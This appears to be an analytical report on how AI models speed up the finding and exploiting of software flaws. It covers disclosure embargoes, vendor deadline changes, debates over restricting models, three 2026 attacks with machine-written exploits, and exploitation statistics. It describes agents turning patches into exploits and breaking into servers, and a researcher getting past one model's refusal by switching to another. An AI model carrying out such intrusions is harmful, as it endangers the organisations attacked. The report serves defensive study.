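Reports of flaws can safely wait in a queue only if attackers don't learn of the flaws first. Maintainers often rely on an embargo, in which the people who know about a flaw agree to say nothing until a patch is ready. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote that embargoes may now provide little secrecy.

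Madhavapeddy had posted a fix for an OCaml web library in a public code repository. The flaw let an outsider reach files outside the permitted folder. Within about ten minutes, according to Willison (2026), someone was probing his website for the flaw, which suggests that automated programs watch public projects for security fixes. The 2011 Firefox study had warned that attackers could spot such fixes.

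Madhavapeddy also tested whether an agent could find the flaw without seeing the fix. Claude Fable refused the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, wrote an exploit from a vague description in under a minute, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Madhavapeddy concluded that he could have exploited the flaw well before the patch was public.

The probes came after the fix was public, so they show that attackers respond quickly to patches but not that they can work from a rumour. The second test shows that a vague description can be enough, but Madhavapeddy already knew the answer and could tell which hint was useful. Flaws of this kind are also fairly simple to exploit. An agent would have much more to do if it started from a rumour about a flaw in a browser's memory handling.

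Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, concluded that agents now find flaws too quickly for existing embargo practices and that open-source projects need new procedures. He pointed to a similar account from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. Schneier drew the same lesson from the case in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), writing that an agent needs only a "mere rumor" of an exploit to find it.

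But Schneier also predicted that the number of reported vulnerabilities would keep rising as models improve, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. The two views are compatible because a program can become safer over several years and still be in more danger in the days before each patch.

Embargoes had failed before the rumour case. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious flaw in Linux, known as Dirty Frag, to the kernel's security team. Details became public despite the embargo, so Kim published the rest, including a working exploit. *vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) argues that so many companies depend on the Linux kernel that they can't all release a patch at the same time. An embargo that includes them all depends on a very large number of people keeping the flaw secret.

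A reader of Schneier's post summarised Madhavapeddy's proposals as developing fixes privately, releasing updates continuously, and using filters to block attacks before users have installed the patch. Developing fixes privately would have prevented the ten-minute probes, but it would not stop an agent working from a rumour.

### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic changed its disclosure policy on 16 November. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that models can now help to write patches, and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Such rediscovery was rare in the BUSBY records. Anthropic says the rate is rising but gives no figure.

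| | Reported in 2026 | Reported from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full details | 45 days | 30 days |

The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days. Anthropic will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and the new limits do not apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner. Google's Project Zero is shortening its deadline more gradually, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

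With a short deadline, users learn about flaws sooner and makers who ignore reports come under pressure, but details of unpatched flaws may be published. That risk is serious for open-source projects, since many of the flaws reported by May were still unpatched in November. Anthropic had not kept to the 90-day limit for some severe flaws, and has given those maintainers 30 more days. It promises to send patches with its reports where it can and to agree on a pace with each project. If those patches are good, 30 days may be enough for many simple flaws, but maintainers will still have to review each patch, since even the best systems in the AI Cyber Challenge wrote some faulty patches.

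### Should developers restrict the models?

The argument for restricting a capable model is that defenders who get it first can repair flaws before attackers use it to find them. Restriction also keeps the model from people who want to attack but lack the skill. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could exploit newly disclosed flaws in hours instead of weeks, which would leave organisations that are slow to fix them badly exposed if anyone could use the model.

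Some critics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. An essay from the think tank CEPA attributes part of the alarm to a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation in the company's favour. It adds that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years. That may be true, but it doesn't show that criminals have them, and restricting access to the model would affect criminals most. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because Glasswing is meant to get flaws found and patched before attackers use them.

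Restricting access also leaves out some defenders. Madhavapeddy pointed out that small open-source projects lacked access to the best models, and asked for the OCaml team to join Glasswing. When Claude refused to help him test the flaw, he switched to DeepSeek and tested it anyway, as an attacker could have done.

Open-weight models are the greatest obstacle to restricting access. Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier and was far weaker than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, which Jaeho Lee used against Firefox, narrowed the gap in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published its weights after the two-week delay. This was less than five months after Glasswing launched.

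The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use such models to run teams of hacking agents on their own machines, where no provider can watch for misuse or close an account. A commentary in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

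This is a strong argument against relying on restriction for long, but not against a short delay. GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview in every respect, so defenders may have had somewhat more than five months. Large companies used that time to ship many more patches than usual. By early September, open-source maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but more than 20,000 candidate flaws still awaited review. A longer delay would help open-source projects only if someone also paid for more people to check the findings and repair the code.

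## Attacks in 2026 that used machine-written exploits

Attackers were already writing exploits with the AI models available to them while AI companies argued over who should have the most capable ones. Investigators described three such cases in detail in 2026. In May Google reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI. In late August an attacker used AI agents to break into hundreds of servers running PaperCut, a print-management program. In November Google described exploit_agent, a system that turned patches into attacks without human involvement.

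### The zero-day reported in May

Prominent cybercriminals had planned to attack many organisations at once with a zero-day, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. It let an attacker who had a valid login skip two-factor authentication, the second check that a site makes after asking for a password.

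GTIG reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thought finding the exploit early might have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the maker issued a patch and that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too. The case is good evidence that criminals had such an exploit, but not that they broke into anything with it.

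GTIG had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. It did not think they had used Gemini, Google's own model. The evidence of AI use came from the exploit, a short Python program. It was full of explanatory comments like those in teaching material, had detailed help menus and a textbook layout, and gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

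The score is the best of these clues. Official scores exist only for reported vulnerabilities, and nobody had reported this one. A criminal has little reason to invent a score for a private tool, but language models often fill in details that similar documents contain. The tidy comments are weaker evidence, since some programmers write that way. A careful attacker could also tell the model to leave them out, so their absence would not show that a person wrote the code.

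These clues are stronger evidence about who wrote the program than about who found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. GTIG bases its argument that AI found the flaw on the kind of flaw it was. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the rule about the second check. Using the exception doesn't crash anything, so a fuzzer would miss it, but a model that reads the code can notice the contradiction. However, people also find such flaws by reading code. Unless GTIG has unpublished evidence, it has better grounds for confidence that AI wrote the program than that AI found the flaw.

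Criminals have more to gain than spies from launching an exploit quickly. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, explained that extortion makes a zero-day hard to keep using for long, so criminals do best to use it quickly on many targets. An extortionist has to contact the victim, who then starts looking for how the attacker got in. Spies can keep an exploit secret for years.

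GTIG also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. GTIG judged that the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI.

### PaperCut: under four hours to the first break-in

Many schools and universities use PaperCut to track and charge for printing. At 9:42 a.m. Australian time on 27 August, the company heard from a customer in education whose server appeared to have been taken over. In PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026), the chief executive says the logs led staff to suspect a zero-day by midday. A second organisation reported similar activity that afternoon. The company released its first emergency patches less than 17 hours after the first report, based on the time given in Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild*.

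PaperCut knew nothing about the first attackers and was more worried about who might follow. Attackers had exploited another flaw in its software in 2023, and much of the damage came after details became public and more groups joined in. The company therefore withheld technical details and urged customers to take their servers off the internet.

A larger wave came within days. GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of sensors that attract and record attacks, traced the wave to an attacker who probably spoke Russian. GreyNoise had been watching one of the attacker's servers since early July.

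| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 23:42 | A customer reports the first known break-in to PaperCut |
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patches |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at a target in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that target's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins |
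| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker's agents ran in OpenAI's Codex but used a Chinese model from DeepSeek. They compared the patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, as Brumley and colleagues had done with Microsoft's programs in 2008, and developed exploits from the differences. They also practised on a small copy of an office network.

Once the main campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations within 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers, which belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries and to some it could not identify. Of these servers, 204 were in education, which GreyNoise attributed to PaperCut's customer base rather than a special interest in schools.

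The attacker collected login details from 280 of the servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3 percent of those identified. Gaining full control took between five minutes and nearly two and a half hours. The attacker had not followed up every break-in when GreyNoise last observed the activity, so the 3 percent isn't a success rate.

The time of just under four hours also leaves out some of the work. The attacker already had servers, a collection of public attack tools and a list of countries to avoid from earlier campaigns. PaperCut's advisory and patches showed where to look. One of the first steps was to search the internet for existing exploits, but it is unclear whether it found anything useful.

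The evidence of AI use is much stronger here than in the May case, because the attacker left a folder of working files open to the internet. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes in which an AI assistant recorded its progress for the next session. One mentions a task "requested by user", and another records that the user had interrupted a long scan. Investigators could rely on these notes instead of guessing from the style of the finished code, but the notes do not identify the model behind every change.

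A person was in charge of the campaign. GreyNoise's timeline shows the agents requesting the operator's permission to continue at 16:04 on the first day. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation."

The agents spent much of their effort dealing with failed attacks. One file groups 291 unsuccessful targets by what went wrong. For 161 of them, the attack reached its last step but did not produce the expected result. The agents changed the code and tried again, and when their own exploits were unreliable, the operator added one from a public toolkit. Some of the 440 break-ins may therefore have depended on an exploit that other people had published.

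At one point, a faulty check in the attacker's project counted attacks as successful before any connection to the victim existed. The mistake was caught and the check changed, probably because the operator wanted usable access, which a false success would not provide. Gezgin and colleagues had seen similar false successes in their tests.

The agents did not always obey instructions. The operator had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in eight of them, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and others in China and Kazakhstan. GreyNoise could not explain the lapses. Somebody may have noticed them, because according to Blackpoint, a later note repeats the ban for Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The files contain no reason for the list, but if the operator was avoiding these countries for fear of their police, the lapses were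 a serious mistake.

### exploit_agent: from patch to attack without a person

Riley (2026) recalls in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that, as recently as September, GTIG had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. On 16 November, GTIG reported one, which it had found on an exposed server where an attacker kept tools and stolen data.

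The system, exploit_agent, continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. It could use several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running on machines the attacker controlled.

The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed rival attackers' web shells. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), victim data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

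The link to Russian speakers comes from comments in the system's files, and GTIG named no group or state. One comment labels the access keys for the language models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". Another is an instruction to enter the keys in the file and "not in the chat", which sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user. If so, the comments are probably in Russian because the user wrote to the assistant in Russian. They are still weak evidence of the attacker's identity, since anyone can have a model write in Russian.

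*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This is narrower than the headline's claim, because it covers only getting into a system, and an attack usually continues with a search for valuable data and other machines. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Information Age that this was the first case the group had identified in which a language model automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access to organisations (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026).

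How often exploit_agent succeeded is unknown, as are the flaws it exploited, the number of organisations it entered and the time it needed after each patch. Its success rate can't be inferred from the stolen data, because the attacker could have got some or all of that data with the password-guessing scripts. The published evidence is equally consistent with success on one patch in a hundred and success on half of them. The word "pilot" suggests an early trial.

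Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who set up an agent, also based on a DeepSeek model, that looked for targets, gathered exploits and launched attacks on its own. The confirmed damage, however, came from exploits that the attacker ran by hand.

Riley reports that GTIG believes attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than on zero-days, because a patched flaw gives them a limited amount of material to study. If so, systems like exploit_agent could attract even attackers who cannot afford the best models.

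### Exploits that do not work

Many machine-written exploits in circulation are useless. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after developers patched two flaws in PHP on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Markovic quotes GTIG's complaint about exploits that "are claimed to work but don't."

The flaws were dangerous even though many of the public exploits for them failed, and defenders who dismissed them for that reason would have made a serious mistake. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaws to reach password data and login secrets at a European government body, and mentions signs that these attackers had used AI agents.

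In seconds, a model can write code that looks like an exploit, and people can publish it without testing it. Testing seems to account for much of the difference between such code and exploits that work. Riley notes that security researchers, including the company Huntress, used language models to write working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. The PaperCut attacker also tested each version and corrected it.

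Broken exploits waste defenders' time, because someone has to find out which ones work. An administrator who tries a broken exploit on an unpatched server and sees nothing happen may also wrongly conclude that the server is safe. Broken exploits probably hinder unskilled attackers too, because they are the least able to tell that the code is at fault. The number of exploits published for a flaw has therefore become a poor guide to how dangerous the flaw is.

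### How much AI contributed

GTIG believes these intrusions work the same way as before. Markovic reports that attackers still get in through stolen logins and unpatched systems, and that the new difficulty for defenders is how quickly and widely automated tools can exploit them.

The causes are easiest to separate in the PaperCut campaign. Other attackers had already used the PaperCut flaws, so the AI agents did not discover them. The first patches had been available for more than four and a half days when the main campaign began. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026), dated 28 August, had warned of attacks and listed a second emergency release. Victims had left their servers open to the internet, against PaperCut's advice. After a break-in, one of the attacker's three routes to controlling a whole network depended on flaws from 2021 that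 the victim had not patched.

An administrator might reasonably have waited a few days for a more stable PaperCut release, even though the attacker needed only a few hours. PaperCut's chief executive acknowledged that upgrades take planning and that some customers had run into new faults after installing them. The company had skipped its usual manual tests with real printers to get the emergency releases out, and it asked customers to patch several times.

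A large attack on PaperCut would probably have happened even without AI. In 2023, before agents could do this kind of work, several groups widely exploited the earlier flaw, as Rapid7 notes. Blackpoint Cyber found no novel exploit technique and thought the agents mainly reduced the human effort needed to research, debug and repeat attacks on hundreds of systems.

The 26-second figure is therefore less informative than it looks, because an ordinary program can send a working exploit to many machines at once, as the Slammer worm did long before language models existed. Blackpoint describes the part of the campaign that attacked up to 200 targets at a time as conventional automation. AI made more difference during the four hours of development before the first break-in, and in making repairs when attacks failed. Even there, it mainly saved labour, because skilled people could already build exploits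 from patches quickly in 2008.

Attackers with few people benefit most from saving labour. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work that small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do. He thought well-funded states still had an advantage in long, sophisticated operations.

GreyNoise concluded that the safeguards on leading American models had not stopped attackers from using AI. The PaperCut campaign used a Chinese model, and exploit_agent could fall back on models that the attacker ran privately. The safeguards may still have forced some attackers to use weaker models, but nobody has measured how much difference that made.

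According to Markovic, GTIG found that automated attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become quieter. Heelan had argued that agents would do best when they could make their mistakes outside the victim's system. The PaperCut attacker built a practice network first, but still made hundreds of failed attempts on real servers. Being noticed matters less to someone attacking 500 organisations for profit than to a spy interested in one ministry. Ordinary defences also helped, and in at least one case a filter from the company Cloudflare blocked the PaperCut attack.

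These three cases are unlikely to be typical. Investigators learned how two of them worked because the attackers had left servers open to the internet. A more careful group would avoid this, and other attackers may be using the same methods without exposing their files. The companies that published the findings sell security services, so they benefit from public concern, although the recovered files make the PaperCut account hard to dismiss.

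## How often and how soon vulnerabilities are exploited

If agents have made exploits cheaper to develop, attackers should be exploiting more vulnerabilities and starting sooner. Counts for 2026 show a clear rise in the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit. There is weaker evidence that they are starting sooner, and the counts cannot show how much of either change is due to AI.

### Google's count

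*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published on 30 September 2026, covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, GTIG counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

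GTIG attributed the increase to the quick exploitation of high-risk flaws, not to "a flood of new zero-days". It calls a flaw high-risk if exploiting it would do notable direct harm and there is no major obstacle to doing so. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports 28 exploited high-risk flaws for 2025 and 75 for the first eight months of 2026. The zero-day averages below come from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The n-day and lower-risk rows are calculated by subtraction.

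| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| High-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Lower-risk | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| N-days | about 3 | about 7 |

The whole increase was in high-risk flaws, which supports the first part of GTIG's explanation. Attackers also had more of these flaws to choose from. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they still made up only 3 percent of the total.

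The second part is less certain. Exploited n-days more than doubled, while exploited zero-days rose by about 38%. But n-days started from a lower base, so their monthly average rose by only about four, compared with about three for zero-days. GTIG rounded its averages, so the two increases could be equal.

The zero-day average also depends heavily on August, when GTIG counted 22. An average of 11 over eight months means about 88 in total, so the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, not far above the 2025 level. One high month isn't a sustained surge, but GTIG will have to revise its explanation if later months look like August.

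### A smaller share of a larger total

Markovic reports that GTIG saw attacks on 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities at 1.4 percent of the number published in the first half of the year, about six times GTIG's percentage.

GTIG counts flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, whereas VulnCheck counts any flaw for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the period, even if the flaw was years old. VulnCheck collects that evidence from many organisations, and it listed 495 flaws in six months. A third of them were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons.

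The share of published flaws that VulnCheck counts as exploited has been falling since it peaked at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number of exploited flaws grew by 10 percent over the previous six months while the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent, which implies that the share fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 percent.

The number of exploited flaws can grow even when the share exploited is low. If attackers exploited a steady 1.4 percent of all flaws, they would exploit about 71 from a month with 5,045 disclosures and about 150 from a month with 10,740. The actual share fell, but the number of exploited flaws still rose. Administrators have to deal with every exploited flaw in the software they run, and a lower share makes those flaws harder to pick out.

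Both companies count exploited flaws, not break-ins. Attackers may use a flaw against one organisation or, as in the PaperCut campaign, against hundreds, so the number of victims could change a great deal without affecting these totals.

### Flaws that AI found

Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the rate was the same for vulnerabilities found without AI.

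The comparison isn't sound because the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3 percent is the share of the AI-found flaws that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4 percent is the number of flaws that attackers began to exploit in a period, including old ones, divided by the number published in that period. A closer comparison uses only new flaws. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the first half of 2026 and that attackers exploited roughly 200 of them, or 0.6 percent, within 31 days. Compared with that rate, the AI-found flaws look more likely to be exploited, although some had probably been public for longer than 31 days. Their rate is also based on only 14 exploited flaws, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

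There is some reason to expect a higher rate of exploitation for flaws found by AI. GTIG found that half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. It thinks this is largely because researchers use their agents to search important infrastructure. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. GTIG called confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

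GTIG warns that public records miss many of these flaws. There is no standard label for a flaw that AI found, and cloud companies often repair such flaws in their own services without publishing an entry. More importantly for automatic exploit generation, both sets of figures cover who found the flaw but not who, or what, wrote the exploit.

### Why published times to exploit differ

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, has published the best-known figures for time to exploit. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. VulnCheck's figure was 120 days for 2025 and fell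 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

A third measure, from Rapid7 (2026), is the time until a flaw enters a public list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. This time can fall if CISA works faster, even if attackers don't.

| Source | Kind of average | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean | Release of the patch | First known exploitation |
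| VulnCheck | Median | Publication of the flaw's public entry | First evidence of exploitation |
| Rapid7 | Median | Publication | Listing by CISA |

Mandiant's average can be negative because zero-day attacks happen before the patch. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second five days after and a third 20 days after. The mean is about −12 days, but the median is five. The first flaw makes the mean negative, although attackers exploited the other two only after a patch was available.

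Attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, as Kutscher infers from the average of −7 days, but the average is poor evidence of this. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023, 97 were zero-days, yet the mean that year was five days after the patch. If the mean covered all 138, the median must have been negative, because attackers exploited most of the flaws before the patch, and a few late attacks pulled the mean above zero.

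The mean also depends on the mix of flaws. If n-days make up more of the total in 2026, as GTIG's count suggests, Mandiant's next figure could rise even if attackers turn each patch into an exploit faster than before. If exploits become easier to write, attackers may also start to use flaws they once ignored, and any they first exploit two months after the patch would raise the mean.

Much of the gap between Mandiant's and VulnCheck's figures comes from which flaws they counted. Mandiant's 2023 set contained only flaws disclosed that year, and it published the analysis in October 2024, so it could not have recorded a delay much longer than 21 months between disclosure and exploitation. VulnCheck's set includes flaws that attackers first exploited many years after publication.

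The starting points also differ, since Mandiant counts from the patch and VulnCheck from the flaw's public entry, which may appear later. An attack between those two dates would be a positive number of days in Mandiant's figures, but VulnCheck would record it as exploitation before publication. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited 29 percent of the flaws on its 2025 list by the day the entry appeared, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.4 percent.

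A surge in new flaws can produce a drop like VulnCheck's, from 120 to 80 days, even if attackers are no faster. If attackers exploit ten of each year's flaws after one month and another ten after a year, the average wait is six and a half months as long as the number of new flaws stays steady. If that number doubles and attackers behave as before, they will exploit 20 new flaws after one month alongside ten old ones after a year, and the average will drop to less than five months.

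VulnCheck's count of early attacks partly supports this explanation. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days in the first half of 2026, in line with its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. If attackers had become much faster in general, this number should have risen. The count may still rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. Mandiant's dates have a similar problem. The true times are almost certainly shorter than its figures, because it relies on the first reported attack and assumes the latest plausible date when a report gives only a rough one.

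All three measures leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. According to a Cloud Security Alliance article, attackers actively exploit more than 54 percent of critical vulnerabilities within a week. That is very hard to reconcile with the totals from GTIG and VulnCheck, so the figure probably describes only critical flaws that attackers exploited at some point. The average of −7 days likewise covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't mean that a typical patch arrives a week too late.

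### How long organisations take to patch

The same article cites a 2026 report by Automox, which sells patching software, in which half of organisations either took five days or more to patch their systems or could not say how long they took. Patching was slower in Microsoft's sample of business devices, where fewer than half were updated after two weeks.

CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12 percent of the n-days of 2023 within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. An organisation that installed every patch within a week would therefore have been ahead of the first known attack on 71 percent of these flaws, and one that took a month would have been ahead on 44 percent. These percentages cover only 41 flaws and date from before agents could do this work. GTIG's BeyondTrust case and the PaperCut campaign show that a week can now be too long, but they don't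 show how often this happens.

No patching schedule could have prevented the first attacks on the 97 zero-days. Prompt patching could still have protected most potential victims, because the time to exploitation is measured only up to the first attack on anyone. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch, and three more did so after it. An organisation that patched at once would have been safe from the later groups, provided nobody had already broken in.

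CISA now advises patching in as little as three days when a flaw shows warning signs such as known attacks, exposure to the internet or an exploit that attackers can automate. Few organisations could test and install every patch that fast now that disclosures have passed 10,000 a month, so they need to identify the dangerous flaws quickly. Defenders could use automatic exploit generation to do this, as Avgerinos and colleagues proposed for Debian.

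### Whether AI is the cause

GTIG said only that "it is possible" attackers find language models more efficient for n-days than for zero-days. That caution is right, because its totals show that attackers used a flaw but not how they wrote the exploit. Investigators recovered an attacker's own files in the PaperCut campaign, but this is rare.

The trend towards faster attacks is also older than capable agents. Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell from 63 days to five between 2018 and 2023, before Fang and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. Exploitation can also evidently double in a year for reasons other than AI. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That is a larger proportional rise than GTIG's for 2026, but Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of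 AI.

Some of the growth comes from changes in how people record vulnerabilities. Garrity links a large rise in exploited flaws from 2024 to three security companies that began assigning many more public entries to WordPress add-ons. VulnCheck itself published the entries for 34 of the 495 flaws on its 2026 list. Epoch AI (2026) notes that part of the surge in severe disclosures may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. It also notes that monthly counts change with later revisions, which raised its highest count before Mythos Preview from about 440 to about 490.

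AI can also raise the number of exploited flaws without writing exploits. Defenders' agents find flaws that attackers may exploit before everyone has installed the patches. Companies are also releasing AI products that contain flaws, and these accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws.

Making exploits easier to produce may not lead to many more attacks if attackers already have more exploits than they use. Of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 with public exploit code, 72 percent had no known attacks, and Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of such code and the timing of attacks. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, but listed only 884 flaws, of any age, as newly exploited that year. Many of those exploits were broken, but the gap is too large for a shortage of exploit code to be the only limit on attacks. Attackers also need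 worthwhile targets that run the flawed software and can be reached through it.

Writing an exploit does seem to delay attacks on difficult flaws, though. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023 that both had public exploits. One, in a WordPress payment add-on, was simple, and attackers used it soon after an exploit appeared. The other was a heap overflow in Fortinet security equipment. An attacker had to deal with ASLR, DEP and a custom encoding scheme, and attacks took much longer to begin. Agents should make the most difference to flaws like the second. If they do, the delay before attacks should shrink more for hard n-days than for easy ones. GTIG's totals and VulnCheck's medians don't separate flaws by difficulty.

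The figures also end too early to settle the matter. VulnCheck's end in June 2026, the month Anthropic released Fable 5, and GTIG's end in August, around the time Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Most of the attacks in both counts therefore came before anyone could run a model that strong on their own machines.
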